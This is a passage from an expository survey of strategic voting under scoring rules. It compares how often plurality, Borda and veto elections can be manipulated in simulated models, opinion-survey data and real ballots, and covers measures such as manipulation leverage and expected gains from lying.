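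Suppose there is one issue, the positions of 1,000 voters follow the standard normal curve, and the candidates are L at −0.1, M at 0.3 and R at 1.5. The midpoint between L and M is 0.1, and 54 per cent of the curve lies to its left, so 540 voters rank L first. The other two midpoints settle the remaining rankings:

- LMR: 540 voters
- MLR: 218
- MRL: 58
- RML: 184

Under plurality, L has a majority, so no group can change the result. Under Borda, L wins with 649 points to 638 for M and 213 for R. If 23 of the 218 MLR voters submit MRL instead, M wins by half a point. They don't need to track how many of them do this, because even if all 218 do, R reaches only 322 points.

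With one issue and three candidates, plurality is manipulable exactly when an outer candidate wins without a majority. If the middle candidate wins, everyone who prefers an outer candidate to the winner already votes for that candidate. If an outer candidate wins with less than half the votes, all the other voters prefer the middle candidate to the winner and can elect the middle candidate by voting together.

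This happened in 28 per cent of Green-Armytage's simulated elections with 99 voters. The rate fell to 21 per cent with four dimensions and 19 per cent with sixteen. For Borda, the corresponding rates were 51, 45 and 42 per cent.

The size of the electorate matters much less in spatial models than under IC. In four dimensions, the rate for plurality is 16 per cent with nine voters and 21 per cent with 2,559. Under IC, it rises from 39 per cent with nine voters to nearly 100 per cent with 999. In a large spatial electorate, the candidates' positions determine the share of voters who hold each ranking, so leads grow in proportion to the number of voters, as they do under IAC.

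### Elections built from opinion surveys

The American National Election Studies (ANES) ask respondents to rate politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage turned the ratings from presidential election years between 1968 and 2008 into rankings, and treated every set of three to six politicians in a given year as an election. This gave 931 elections with three candidates, and between 1,500 and 1,900 each with four, five and six candidates.

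Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, added data from the Politbarometer, a regular survey of German voters. They built 126,637 three-candidate elections from 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, each typically with about 1,000 respondents.

Both studies check one group for each losing candidate, as described earlier. For plurality, this only requires counting the group's members. For Borda, Green-Armytage's program ranks the losing candidate first on all the group's ballots and gives the next places to rivals who still can't catch up with that candidate. It then fills in the rest of the ballots one at a time to keep the other rivals behind.

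The table compares the results with the earlier figures for IC and IAC. Green-Armytage did not test veto.

| Share some group can manipulate, three candidates | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC, 150 voters | 98% | 99.6% | 41% |
| IAC, large electorate | 29% | 50% | 52% |
| Spatial model, four dimensions, 99 voters | 21% | 45% | – |
| ANES survey | 29% | 55% | – |
| Politbarometer survey | 22.5% | 38% | 45% |

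The German figures are all somewhat lower than those for IAC, but the rules rank in the same order. Green-Armytage and colleagues also tested the scoring rules between these three. The rate rises by about three percentage points for each extra tenth of a point given to second place until just past Borda, then levels off at 45 per cent, much as under IAC.

The comparison covered 54 rules. The rules' resistance scores from the German survey correlate at 0.99 with those from the American survey and 0.98 with those from IAC, but only 0.57 with those from IC. IC is therefore a poor guide even to which rules are safer. A one-dimensional spatial model is also unrealistic, because it implies that with three candidates no voter ranks the middle one last, and voters' rankings of real politicians don't fit that pattern.

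Although the surveys are real, most of these trios of politicians never ran against one another, and respondents might have ranked them differently after a campaign. The data for each trio also include only respondents who rated all three politicians, which leaves out people who had not heard of one of them.

### Compromising and burying in the same electorate

*Strategic voting and nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011 draft) gives a variant of the earlier Florida example. Of every 100 voters, 49 rank Bush first, Gore second and Nader third. Another 48 rank Gore first, half of them with Bush second and half with Nader. The last three rank Nader first and Gore second.

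Under plurality, Bush beats Gore by 49 votes to 48, and the three Nader supporters can elect Gore by voting for him instead. Under Borda, Gore wins with 74 points to 61 for Bush and 15 for Nader, but the Bush supporters can change the result by ranking Gore below Nader. If all 49 do so, Gore falls to 49½ points, Nader rises to 39½, and Bush wins with 61.

Green-Armytage measured each of the two tactics separately by checking whether a losing candidate would win if everyone who prefers that candidate to the winner used only that tactic.

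| Share of elections where the tactic works | Plurality, compromising | Borda, compromising | Borda, burying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANES, 3 candidates | 29% | 20% | 30% |
| ANES, 6 candidates | 70% | 65% | 54% |
| Spatial, four dimensions, 3 candidates | 20% | 12% | 29% |
| Spatial, four dimensions, 6 candidates | 72% | 36% | 59% |
| IC, 29 voters, 3 candidates | 70% | 49% | 23% |

Burying never works under plurality, so the table has no burying column for that rule. Under Borda with three candidates, burying works more often than compromising in the survey and spatial elections but less often under IC.

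The reason is the strength of the third candidate. Under IC, c is usually close behind a and b, so c wins if all the *bac* voters bury a, as shown earlier. If the *cba* voters compromise on b instead, c loses points. When c is far behind, as Nader is in the example, the *bac* voters can bury a without electing c.

The test requires every member to use the tactic, so it misses cases where a well-chosen part of the group could succeed by burying. This partly explains the low figure for IC.

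Green-Armytage also tried the two tactics together, with every manipulator ranking the target first and the winner last. Under plurality, this works whenever any plan does. Under Borda, it works in 92 per cent of the manipulable spatial elections and 99 per cent of the manipulable survey elections. Groups therefore rarely need to divide their ballots in the careful way that makes Borda manipulation hard to compute in the worst case.

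### More candidates

Adding candidates raises the rates in every data source, though more slowly than under IAC.

| Candidates | Plurality, spatial | Plurality, ANES | Borda, spatial | Borda, ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 29% | 45% | 55% |
| 4 | 42.5% | 50.5% | 70% | 78% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 62% | 83% | 88.5% |
| 6 | 74% | 70% | 91% | 92% |

The spatial figures are for four dimensions and 99 voters. Large leads don't disappear in spatial elections as they do under IAC, because a candidate near the centre keeps an advantage however many others run. But these leads give little protection once there are ten candidates, when the simple plan alone succeeds in 96 per cent of spatial elections under plurality and 98 per cent under Borda.

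### Ballots from real elections

The American Psychological Association (APA), whose members rank the candidates for its presidency, was an early source of real ballots. *Social choice observed* (Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs, 1984) studied five APA elections, and Durand lists it among the empirical comparisons of manipulation rates. A companion study, *An empirical study of some election systems* (Coombs, Cohen and Chamberlin, 1984), compared how often different rules elect the Condorcet winner and how consistent their results are when only some of the candidates stand.

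*The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, a later analysis of four APA elections, describes the rankings as "likely sincere". *The robust beauty of APA presidential elections* extends the comparison to thirteen elections and reports that plurality, Borda, veto and four other rules often agree on the winner.

Such agreement removes one source of manipulation. If plurality or Borda elects a while a majority prefers b, that majority can always elect b by coordinating its ballots. But voters can sometimes manipulate a rule even when it elects the Condorcet winner, as they can with Borda in the earlier nine-voter example.

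Nicolaus Tideman later tested manipulation directly on 87 elections. Green-Armytage reports that instant-runoff voting was the least manipulable of the seven rules Tideman compared, and that plurality was less manipulable than Borda.

Durand's 2026 tests use two much larger sets. The FairVote set comes from 162 American elections held under instant-runoff voting, with 1,560 to 299,107 voters each. In the Netflix set, films are the candidates and the people who rated them are the voters. It has 2,243 rating profiles, with 1,000 to 91,880 voters each. Both sets cover three to eleven candidates.

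Durand found much lower manipulation rates in the FairVote set than in the Netflix set. A majority of voters rank the same candidate first in 37 per cent of the FairVote profiles but in only 5 per cent of the Netflix ones. Plurality can't be manipulated in those profiles, so its manipulation rate can't exceed 63 per cent in the FairVote set or 95 per cent in the Netflix set.

In both sets, with five or more candidates, plurality is the least manipulable of the three main scoring rules, followed by Borda and then veto, which is close to the maximum of 100 per cent. In the Netflix set, instant-runoff voting stays below 12 per cent for every number of candidates.

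### How well the predicted order held

The Perturbed Culture thresholds predict which rules have higher rates, but not the rates themselves. If real elections differ in how much voters agree, a rule's rate is roughly the share of elections in which agreement is below its threshold. A rule with a higher threshold then has a higher rate in any collection of elections, although the rates vary between collections.

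Durand found that with five candidates, the predicted order closely matches the observed order in both sets, and plurality, Borda and veto all appear where the model places them. The main exceptions are two rules that are not scoring rules. The model had no parameters to adjust, so the match doesn't come from fitting it to the data.

The model also predicts that with three candidates, plurality has the same threshold as maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. Borda likewise has the same threshold as Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. In the Netflix set, the manipulation rates in each pair are about the same with three candidates, but as candidates are added, the scoring rule (plurality or Borda) becomes more manipulable than the other rule.

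Veto fits the model less well. With few candidates, it is less manipulable relative to other rules than the model predicts, and it becomes more manipulable than Borda only as the number of candidates grows. There is less evidence for elections with many candidates, since only 72 of the Netflix rating profiles have eleven films.

### Filling in missing preferences

A scoring rule needs a full ranking from every voter, but neither of Durand's data sets has one. Netflix users give each film from one to five stars, so anyone who rates eleven films leaves at least 7 of the 55 pairs tied. Many FairVote ballots allow only three choices, and a voter who ranks three of eleven candidates leaves 28 of the 55 pairs unordered.

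Durand puts tied or unranked candidates in random order. To average out this randomness, the Netflix set includes five random versions of each rating profile (11,215 in total), and the FairVote set includes 62 versions of each of its 162 elections (10,044 in total). The repetition doesn't add elections, so if half of the 162 elections were manipulable, the standard error from having so few would still be about four percentage points.

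The treatment of ties can decide whether a profile counts as manipulable. Suppose that under plurality a has 450 votes, b has 410 and c has 140. The supporters of a and b all put c last, and the supporters of c have no preference between a and b. The studies would treat the 140 differently:

- Durand's random order makes about 70 of them prefer b to a. With their votes, b reaches 480 and wins, so the profile is manipulable.
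- Green-Armytage's first study keeps only respondents with strict rankings. Without the 140, a has a majority and the profile is safe.
- Green-Armytage and colleagues count each tied ballot as half of one ranking and half of the other, but a voter who is indifferent between a and b has no reason to help b. The profile is again safe.

Random filling can also hide a manipulation. Suppose a has 485 votes, b has 375 and c has 140, and c's supporters all prefer b to a but left this off their ballots. By voting for b, they could elect b with 515 votes. Random filling ranks b above a for only about 70 of them, which would bring b to 445 votes, not enough to beat a.

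The effect is largest for veto. A voter who ranks three of eleven candidates doesn't reveal who is last, so the filling procedure picks the last-placed candidate from the other eight. Suppose 50 per cent of 10,000 voters leave out a, 58 per cent leave out b, and all of these voters rank three candidates. Then b is left off 800 more ballots than a but gets only about 100 more last places (725 against 625). Part of veto's high rate in the FairVote set could therefore come from the filling.

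### Why Borda and veto stay high

Plurality is manipulable much less often in recorded elections than under impartial culture (IC) because one candidate is usually well ahead. More than 99 per cent of the profiles in each of Durand's two datasets have a Condorcet winner, and leads are large compared with the number of voters who could gain by voting untruthfully. A large lead in popularity protects the winner less under Borda and veto.

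Consider an election under Borda with two serious candidates and m − 2 hopeless ones. Everyone who ranks a first ranks b second, and the rest rank b first. If b's supporters all move a to last place and spread the hopeless candidates over the places in between, b wins whenever a's share of first places is below

(m − 1)/m.

With three candidates, a needs two thirds of the first places to be safe, as shown earlier. With five, a needs 80 per cent, and with eleven, 91 per cent. The thresholds are this high because b's supporters can rank the hopeless candidates above a without any danger of electing them. Many real elections have such candidates, whereas under IC every candidate is a contender.

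Under veto, as shown earlier, a few last places decide which of the popular candidates wins. Let β be the share of voters who rank b last. To elect b, its supporters need to give each of the m − 1 rivals slightly more last places than that. Even if the rivals had no other last places, this would take only a little over

(m − 1)β

of the electorate. If there are five candidates and 2 per cent of voters rank b last, just over 8 per cent of voters are enough, and they only need to prefer b to the winner. In the electorate with L, M and R, M wins under veto because nobody ranks it last, while 242 voters rank L last. If 243 of L's 540 supporters put M last instead of R, L wins.

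Under veto, the group has to divide its last-place votes among rivals, because if all its members put the same candidate last, another popular rival often wins. Groups voting under Borda usually don't have this problem, as the success of the simple plan shows.

### What recorded ballots leave out

These rates depend on the assumption that the recorded rankings are truthful. Green-Armytage argues in the draft that survey respondents have no obvious incentive to give insincere ratings, because a survey doesn't elect anyone. Netflix users have a reason to be honest, since their ratings determine which films the service recommends to them.

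Some ballots in actual elections may already be strategic. Suppose the three Nader supporters in the plurality example expect a close race and vote for Gore, who then beats Bush 51 to 49. Someone who takes these ballots as truthful would see that Gore has a majority and record the election as safe from manipulation, even though the Nader supporters manipulated it. Rates of manipulability estimated from plurality elections would therefore be too low, by an amount that can't be determined from the ballots.

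The FairVote ballots are less prone to this problem, because voters seldom gain by lying under instant-runoff voting. But a voter who can rank only three of eleven candidates might give her third ranking to a candidate with a chance of winning instead of her true third choice.

Voters sometimes vote strategically under the Borda rule. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) cites evidence of this from the 1991 election of presidential candidates in Kiribati, a Pacific island state that uses a variant of the rule.

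Candidates may also be strategic about whether to run. In Green-Armytage's spatial elections with three candidates and four dimensions, a losing candidate could have produced a winner they preferred by withdrawing in 9.1 per cent of elections under plurality, compared with 0.6 per cent under Borda. Candidates who would have split a plurality vote may therefore never run, and voters who would have had to compromise can then vote truthfully.

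## Can scoring rules be compared without assuming a voter model?

Every manipulation rate depends on how much weight each profile gets, and changing the weights can reverse the ranking of the rules. IC and IAC, for example, rank plurality and veto in opposite orders. One way to avoid weights is to check whether every profile that voters can manipulate under one rule is also manipulable under another. Another is to find each rule's worst profile and measure how much voters can achieve by lying there.

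### Do one rule's manipulable profiles include another's?

In 2013, Pathak and Sönmez proposed a comparison for school admissions that needs no such model. Applied to voting, it counts rule A as at least as manipulable as rule B if, in every profile where some voter can gain by lying under B, some voter can also gain by lying under A. The voter and the lie may differ. When this holds, A's individual manipulation rate is at least as high as B's under every voter model.

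Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, applied the definition to k-approval and to truncated versions of Borda. The truncated rule k-Borda gives k points to first place, k − 1 to second and so on, and nothing below place k. It is plurality when k = 1 and the full Borda count when k is one less than the number of candidates. They considered manipulation by single voters and broke ties alphabetically.

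They found that no two k-approval rules can be ordered in this way, whatever the number of voters and candidates, and that no two k-Borda rules can be ordered when there are three or more voters. These profiles, with only four voters and three candidates, show why, since in each one a single voter can gain under exactly one of the three main rules.

| Truthful ballots | Plurality | Veto | Borda |
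|---|---|---|---|
| bac, bac, bac, bac | safe | **manipulable** | safe |
| bac, bac, acb, cab | **manipulable** | safe | safe |
| acb, acb, bca, bca | safe | safe | **manipulable** |

- When all four voters hold bac, plurality and Borda elect b, everyone's favourite. Under veto, a and b tie with four points each and a wins the tie. One voter can elect b by submitting bca.
- With bac, bac, acb and cab, b wins under plurality with two votes. The cab voter can switch to a, which then ties with b and wins. Under veto and Borda, a wins, and the most a single bac voter can do by burying a is to produce a tie, which a also wins.
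- With acb, acb, bca and bca, a wins a 2–2 tie under plurality, and the bca voters already vote for b. Under veto, c wins with four points, and anyone who puts c last elects her own last choice. Under Borda, all three candidates tie and a wins, but a bca voter can elect c by submitting cba.

The sets of profiles that are manipulable under two scoring rules may not overlap. With two voters and three candidates, none of the 4 profiles that are manipulable under plurality is among the 14 that are manipulable under Borda. Borda is therefore not more manipulable than plurality in Pathak and Sönmez's sense, despite its higher rate.

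The only exception is truncated Borda with two voters. Any profile manipulable under k-Borda is then also manipulable under a rule with a larger k, as long as that rule still gives no points to the last two places. For example, with four candidates, every profile manipulable under plurality is also manipulable under (2, 1, 0, 0). Suppose the ballots are cabd and bcda. Under plurality, b wins the tie with c, and the first voter can elect a by voting for it. Under (2, 1, 0, 0), c wins with three points, and the second voter can elect b by submitting bdac.

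The proof uses the fact that raising k by one gives an extra point to every candidate in the top k + 1 places of a ballot. Suppose the two rules elect the same candidate when both voters are truthful, and a lie elects x under the smaller k. If x is in the top k + 1 places of both ballots, it gains two points, and no rival can gain more. If not, x had only tied with the other voter's favourite, and both gain one point. Either way, x still wins under the larger k. If the two rules elect different candidates when both voters are truthful, the voter whose favourite won under the smaller k can make it win under the larger k by ranking everyone else in the reverse of the other voter's order.

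This argument fails for the full Borda count. When one of two voters reverses the other's ranking, all candidates tie, and the tie-break may elect someone the liar dislikes.

Teplova and Ianovski conclude that the definition is ill-suited to voting because a single profile, however rare, can prevent two rules from being ordered. They also considered a weaker definition by Arribillaga and Massó, which compares rules by the rankings whose holders could gain from voting untruthfully in some profile. This definition can't distinguish between rules that treat candidates alike, because renaming the candidates turns one manipulable ranking into any other.

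*Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) uses only the best and worst results each ballot could produce. A rule is obviously manipulable if some lie has a better best case or a better worst case than the truthful ballot. With n voters and m candidates, k-approval is obviously manipulable exactly when n ≤ (m − 2)/(m − k). For example, suppose two voters use veto with four candidates, and one of them ranks the candidates b, c, a, d. If she truthfully puts d last, a wins unless the other voter vetoes it. If she puts a last instead, her worst possible result is c, which she prefers to a. But no k-approval rule is obviously manipulable once there are at least as many voters as candidates, so this test can't rank these rules in ordinary elections.

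### How many truthful votes is a lie worth?

Instead of lying, a voter could bring like-minded people to the polls. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) compare the two strategies in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* They define a rule's manipulation leverage for n voters as the smallest number k such that, in every n-voter profile, a voter does at least as well with k or more extra copies of her truthful ballot as with any single false ballot. If k depends on the tie-breaking order, they use the worst order. A strategyproof rule has leverage 0.

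The words "or more" matter for rules such as instant-runoff voting, under which extra truthful ballots can hurt the voter. Extra truthful ballots can't hurt the voter under a scoring rule, because a new ballot can lift another candidate past the winner only if it ranks that candidate above the winner.

Their example has four candidates, and using 13 voters makes every count a whole number. One voter ranks the candidates wxyz, one zwxy, three xyzw, three yzwx and five zyxw. Under Borda, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, z wins by one point. The wxyz voter can lie by submitting ywxz, or she can add copies of her truthful ballot.

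| Candidate | All truthful | She submits ywxz | One truthful copy | Two truthful copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 8 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| x | 17 | 16 | 19 | 21 |
| y | 26 | **28** | 27 | **28** |
| z | **27** | 27 | 27 | 27 |

The lie elects y, her third choice, instead of z, her last. One extra truthful ballot produces a tie, and two elect y outright, so the lie is worth two votes. The same lie elects y under instant-runoff voting, but if ties go against her, she needs 12 extra truthful ballots to do at least as well, enough to give w a majority.

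### Leverage of the main scoring rules

Berker and colleagues prove that Borda's leverage with m candidates is m − 2, however many people vote. Suppose a voter's lie elects b instead of a. Her truthful ballot ranks b at least one place above a, and a ballot can rank b at most m − 1 places above a. The lie therefore moves the gap by at most m − 2 points, so b was at most m − 2 points behind a, and no further behind anyone else. Each extra copy of her truthful ballot gives b at least one point more than any candidate she ranks below b. After m − 2 copies, none of those candidates is ahead of b.

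For plurality, the leverage is (n − 1)/2, rounded up. Suppose 13 voters choose among w, x and y. Six vote for x, six vote for y, and ties go to y. The remaining voter ranks w first, x second and y third. If she votes for x, x wins 7–6. Extra truthful ballots add votes only to w, so she needs six of them for w to win with seven votes.

Rules that give first and second place the same score, including veto and every other k-approval rule with k of at least 2, have no finite leverage, because extra truthful copies of a ballot never separate the voter's first and second choices. In the earlier profile where all four voters hold bac, one voter can elect b under veto by moving a to last place. Each extra bac ballot gives a and b one point each, so they stay tied and a still wins, however many are added.

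| Manipulation leverage | 5 candidates, 1,000 voters | 100 candidates, 8 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3 | 98 |
| Plurality | 500 | 4 |
| k-approval with k of at least 2 | not finite | not finite |

Borda has the lowest leverage of any scoring rule when m − 2 is less than (n − 1)/2, and plurality does otherwise, though the proof covers only electorates whose size is a multiple of four. Like Borda's, the leverage of any other rule whose score drops at every place stops growing as voters are added, but at a higher level. With three candidates and a large electorate, leverage is 9 for both (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0), compared with 1 for Borda.

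A leverage that doesn't grow with the electorate has a further advantage when every voter can choose between lying and voting truthfully with extra copies of her ballot. Suppose three voters hold abc, bca and cab, ties go to a, and each truthful voter gets k extra copies. Under plurality, the candidates tie and a wins. If the bca voter gives up her copies and submits cab, c wins with k + 2 votes to k + 1, so she gains however large k is. Under Borda, one extra copy each prevents this, because her single false ballot can at best bring c level with a.

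### Why leverage can't stay below m − 2

For a scoring rule, the limit follows from the earlier result about a voter who ranks b just above a, with the smallest step in the score vector between them. By lying, she can help b against a at least as much as m − 1 truthful ballots would. She therefore needs at least m − 2 extra copies of her truthful ballot to match the lie, unless fewer copies elect someone she likes better, as can happen under plurality.

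Berker and colleagues prove that the limit applies to any rule that treats voters equally and lets every candidate win in some profile, not only to scoring rules. If a number K caps such a rule's leverage for all electorate sizes, K is at least m − 2. The cap means that if we replace any ballot with K + 1 copies of a ranking, the new winner is never lower on that ranking than the old one.

1. Extend the rule to profiles with fractional numbers of ballots by scaling them up to whole numbers.
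2. Find points that are arbitrarily close to profiles electing each of the m candidates. This step uses Sperner's lemma. If we cut a triangle, or its higher-dimensional version, into small pieces and label the corners under certain boundary conditions, some piece has every label. Here the labels are the winners.
3. Near these points, each ballot has a definite pull between any two candidates, much like the difference between their scores. The cap implies that a ballot ranking x above y pulls towards x at least 1/T as strongly as any other ballot can.
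4. Arrange the candidates in a cycle. After rescaling, the pulls between neighbours add up to zero on every ballot, just as the score differences a − b, b − c and c − a do.
5. Choose the neighbouring pair whose pull varies least from ballot to ballot. Take a ranking that follows the cycle and breaks it at that pair, and compare it with its reverse. The other m − 1 pulls all change in the same direction, each by at least 1/T of its range. The chosen pair's pull must offset all of them, but it can't change by more than its own range, which is the smallest. So (m − 1)/T is at most 1, and K is at least m − 2.

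The proof came out of repeated exchanges with the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol, and Berker and colleagues then substantially rewrote it.

Both conditions on the rule are necessary, since a dictatorship has leverage 0, and a rule that applies Borda to three fixed candidates and ignores the rest has leverage 1. The theorem does not rule out a rule whose leverage grows slowly with the electorate, for example in proportion to √n, and is therefore lower than both Borda's and plurality's in some elections.

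### A small leverage with many manipulable profiles

Leverage describes only the worst profile, so it does not show how often voters can gain by lying. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of voters hold abc and 40 per cent hold bac. The minority can elect b under Borda by lying together, even though Borda's leverage with three candidates is only 1. Nobody can gain by lying under plurality there, although its leverage is about half the number of voters.

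Borda can thus have the lowest leverage and still be manipulable in more elections than plurality, as it is in survey data and in ballots from real elections. Berker and colleagues find no clear correlation between leverage and other measures of manipulability. Their results also apply only to voters who lie alone, not to groups.

Plurality has high leverage because of profiles where two candidates share nearly all the votes. Under IC with three candidates and 10,000 voters, when two candidates are tied for first, the third is on average about 56 votes behind. A voter who likes the third candidate best would then need around 56 extra truthful ballots, rather than the 5,000 needed when the other two split nearly all the votes. Berker and colleagues suggest averaging leverage over voter models or real data, but this would again require weighting the profiles.

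### Saari's geometric comparison

Saari's *Susceptibility to manipulation* (1990) compares scoring rules by how easily a few voters can reverse the order of two candidates. This comparison assumes a voter model, because it treats every division of the voters among the rankings as equally likely. In a large electorate, this is the impartial anonymous culture (IAC) model.

Saari represents each profile as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters with each ranking. The points where candidates a and b tie form a flat boundary. A few untruthful ballots move the profile only slightly, so they can reverse their order only if the profile is in a thin layer beside the boundary. The layer's volume depends on the boundary's area and on the layer's thickness, which is how far the untruthful ballots move the profile towards the boundary.

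According to Saari, the equal steps in Borda's score vector keep the boundary small enough to outweigh the larger effect of each lie. Saari claims that Borda is the least susceptible scoring rule with three candidates, while plurality and veto are the most susceptible. For four candidates, Saari's least susceptible rule is 2-approval, and for five it is (1, 1, ½, 0, 0), with Borda only slightly more susceptible.

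The three-candidate claim doesn't hold up. Saari leaves out some corners of the region whose volume the calculation needs. Working out the chance of a near-tie directly, under the same assumptions, shows that the measure for the rule (1, λ, 0) is proportional to

(1 + λ(1 − λ)) / (2 + λ(1 − λ)).

This is largest at λ = ½, so Borda is the most susceptible of these rules, about 11 per cent more so than plurality and veto. Saari assumes that a voter who wants b to beat a is equally likely to have the ranking bac or cba, so the average shift from a lie is the same under every rule, as shown earlier. Near-ties are most common under Borda, which is also why Borda gave a particular voter the highest chance of gaining under IC.

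Saari also argues that, with suitable assumptions about who lies, any scoring rule can be made to look the least susceptible. Plurality and veto illustrate this when a and b are the only serious contenders. If nobody ranks c first, voters have no reason to lie under plurality because they already vote for a or b, but under veto a bac voter can gain by vetoing a instead of c. If nobody ranks c last, voters have no reason to lie under veto because they already veto a or b, but under plurality a cba voter can gain by voting for b instead of c.

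## Does lying still pay when the other ballots are uncertain or untruthful?

The manipulation rates so far apply when manipulators know every other ballot and everyone else votes truthfully. A voter who doesn't know the other ballots can, by lying, elect someone she likes less than the candidate who would have won if she had voted truthfully. She therefore has to weigh how a lie might improve the result against how it might worsen it.

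### The expected gain from a lie

Suppose a plurality voter ranks c first, b second and a last. Her utility, which measures how much she values each result, is 1 if c wins, u if b wins and 0 if a wins. If she votes for b instead of c, she gains u if her switch changes the winner from a to b. She loses 1 if it changes the winner from c to a, and 1 − u if it changes the winner from c to b.

Her expected gain is the sum of these changes in utility, each multiplied by its probability. Write p(a,b) for the probability that one more vote would decide the election between a and b, and likewise for the other pairs. Lying pays on average if

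u × p(a,b) > p(a,c) + 2(1 − u) × p(b,c).

The factor of 2 appears because moving a vote from c to b changes the gap between them by two.

If she knows only that the others vote as under IC, the three probabilities are equal. The condition becomes u > 1 + 2(1 − u), or u > 1, which is impossible because she prefers c to b. So she should vote truthfully, even though a voter with full information could gain by lying in 16.8 per cent of such elections with 150 voters.

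The same holds for Borda. A voter with the ranking bac who buries a takes half a point from a and gives it to c. c then gains a full point on a, while b gains only half a point, so the lie does more harm than good if every pair of candidates is equally likely to be close. Kube and Puppe (2008) also note in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* that truthful Borda voting is optimal for someone who thinks all the others' ballots are equally likely.

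A poll can change this. Suppose 10,000 people vote under plurality, and a poll leads the voter to expect 37.5 per cent each for a and b and 25 per cent for c. Her favourite, c, has practically no chance of winning, so p(a,c) and p(b,c) are close to zero and she gains on average by voting for b whenever u is positive. But p(a,b) is only about 0.46 per cent, so if u is one half, her expected gain is about 0.23 per cent of the difference in utility between her best and worst results.

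The Gibbard-Satterthwaite obstacle to a rule under which lying never helps a voter can remain even when voters have only beliefs about the other ballots. Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023), in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, report that the impossibility persists if voters think the others draw their rankings independently from a fixed distribution. They also consider it reasonable for a voter to believe that other people's votes are correlated. If the plurality voter above expects others to lean towards her own ranking, c is likely to be in the close race and she has less reason to vote for another candidate.

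### The largest expected gain

Carroll (2013), in *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives*, measures a rule by the largest expected gain a voter could get from lying, across all possible true rankings, lies and beliefs. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the voter believes that the others draw their ballots independently from the same distribution.

For plurality, the proof uses a voter who thinks that the others will split evenly between b and c, while her own favourite, a, gets no other votes. Suppose she likes c almost as much as a and the number of other voters, N, is even. If the others tie, b wins the tie-break unless she votes for c. Her expected gain is therefore almost equal to the probability of a tie, which is about

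√(2/(πN)).

That is 8 per cent with 100 other voters, 0.8 per cent with 10,000 and 0.08 per cent with a million. With many candidates, different beliefs produce the largest gain. If the voter expects b and c each to get just over 1/m of the votes, and each of the other candidates slightly less, the chance that one vote decides between b and c is about ½√(m/(πN)). This exceeds the figure for the even split when there are more than eight candidates.

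To apply the same measure to Borda, suppose everyone else ranks a and b in the top two places, in either order with equal probability, and the voter ranks b first and a second. If she moves a to last place, she changes the gap between them by m − 2 places, while each of the other ballots contributes only one place. With three or four candidates, her expected gain is the same √(2/(πN)) as under plurality. With ten, she can overcome four possible leads instead of one, so with 10,000 other voters her expected gain reaches 3.2 per cent. Borda's largest expected gain is at least this high, and it grows with the number of candidates.

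These gains shrink in proportion to 1/√N, and in principle another rule might do better. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) reports that Carroll also showed that an impossibility theorem for voters with independent beliefs still holds for deterministic rules, which don't use chance, even if voters ignore gains that shrink faster than N^(−3/2). With 10,000 voters, N^(−3/2) is one in a million, so the theorem doesn't rule out gains far below plurality's 0.8 per cent.

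### Groups that have only a forecast

A coalition can also act on probabilities. In the work by Lu and colleagues mentioned earlier, the coalition knows the distribution from which the truthful voters draw their rankings, but not their ballots. It casts the ballots most likely to elect one particular candidate, d.

Under k-approval with IC or IAC, they prove that the best plan is to approve d on every ballot and spread the remaining approvals as evenly as possible over the rivals. For example, nine manipulators using 2-approval with four candidates should give three approvals to each rival. With full information, the manipulators would give their spare approvals to rivals too far behind to win, but here they can't tell which rivals those will be. For Borda with three candidates and an even number of manipulators, the best plan is to rank the two rivals second equally often, or very nearly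 so.

For other distributions, their program draws sample elections from the forecast and finds the ballots that elect d in as many of them as possible. They tested it on Borda elections with six candidates, ten manipulators and preferences from the Mallows model. The table gives the share of elections in which the ten ballots made d win.

| Truthful voters | φ = 0.6, d second in the reference ranking | φ = 0.8, d second | φ = 0.8, d third | φ = 1 (IC) |
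|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 68% | 41% | 46% |
| 200 | 6% | 41% | 7% | 34% |
| 400 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 21% |
| 600 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 17% |

As with full information, agreement among voters protects a strong favourite: at φ = 0.6, ten manipulators among 200 voters rarely succeed.

The table overstates the effect of lying because it compares the result with one in which the ten don't vote. Under IC, ten truthful voters who rank d first and disagree about the rest give d an average lead of 30 points over each rival, the same as the evenly spread false ballots do. Much of the 46 per cent therefore comes from adding ten votes for d. The comparison is more informative when d is second in the reference ranking, because truthful supporters of d would then often give many points to the favourite.

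Lu and colleagues also used ballots from the Dublin West constituency in the 2002 Irish election, which had nine candidates. They estimated a mixture of three Mallows models from 3,000 ballots, as a group might do after extensive polling, and computed the best Borda ballots for ten manipulators. They then tested these ballots in elections drawn from 3,800 complete rankings. The manipulators often succeeded when their candidate, d, was one of the two strongest, but much less often when d was the fifth strongest. The forecast success rates were reasonably close to the actual ones.

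The winner was on average at most about 3 per cent worse in the Dublin data and 4 per cent worse in the Mallows elections, measured by the truthful voters' Borda points. The damage was small because a group of ten can elect only a candidate who was already close to winning, and under Borda such a candidate has wide support.

### How many ballots a voter must know to lie safely

Some voters may refuse to take any risk and lie only when the lie is safe, meaning that it sometimes helps and never hurts, whatever the unknown voters do. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, measure a rule by the smallest number of other ballots a voter must know before she can have a safe lie. The higher this number, the harder the rule is to manipulate safely.

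For large electorates with n voters and m candidates, they prove that every scoring rule requires between about n/m known ballots (veto) and n/2 (plurality).

Under plurality with 100 voters, a voter must know at least 51 of the other ballots before a lie can help her without any risk. Suppose she ranks c first, b second and a last, and knows of 50 votes for a and one for b. Even if she and all 48 unknown voters chose c, it would get only 49 votes, so she loses nothing by voting for b instead. If all 48 choose b, her vote for b produces a 50–50 tie instead of a win for a. If she knew only 50 ballots, c could still tie with a, so the same lie would carry a risk.

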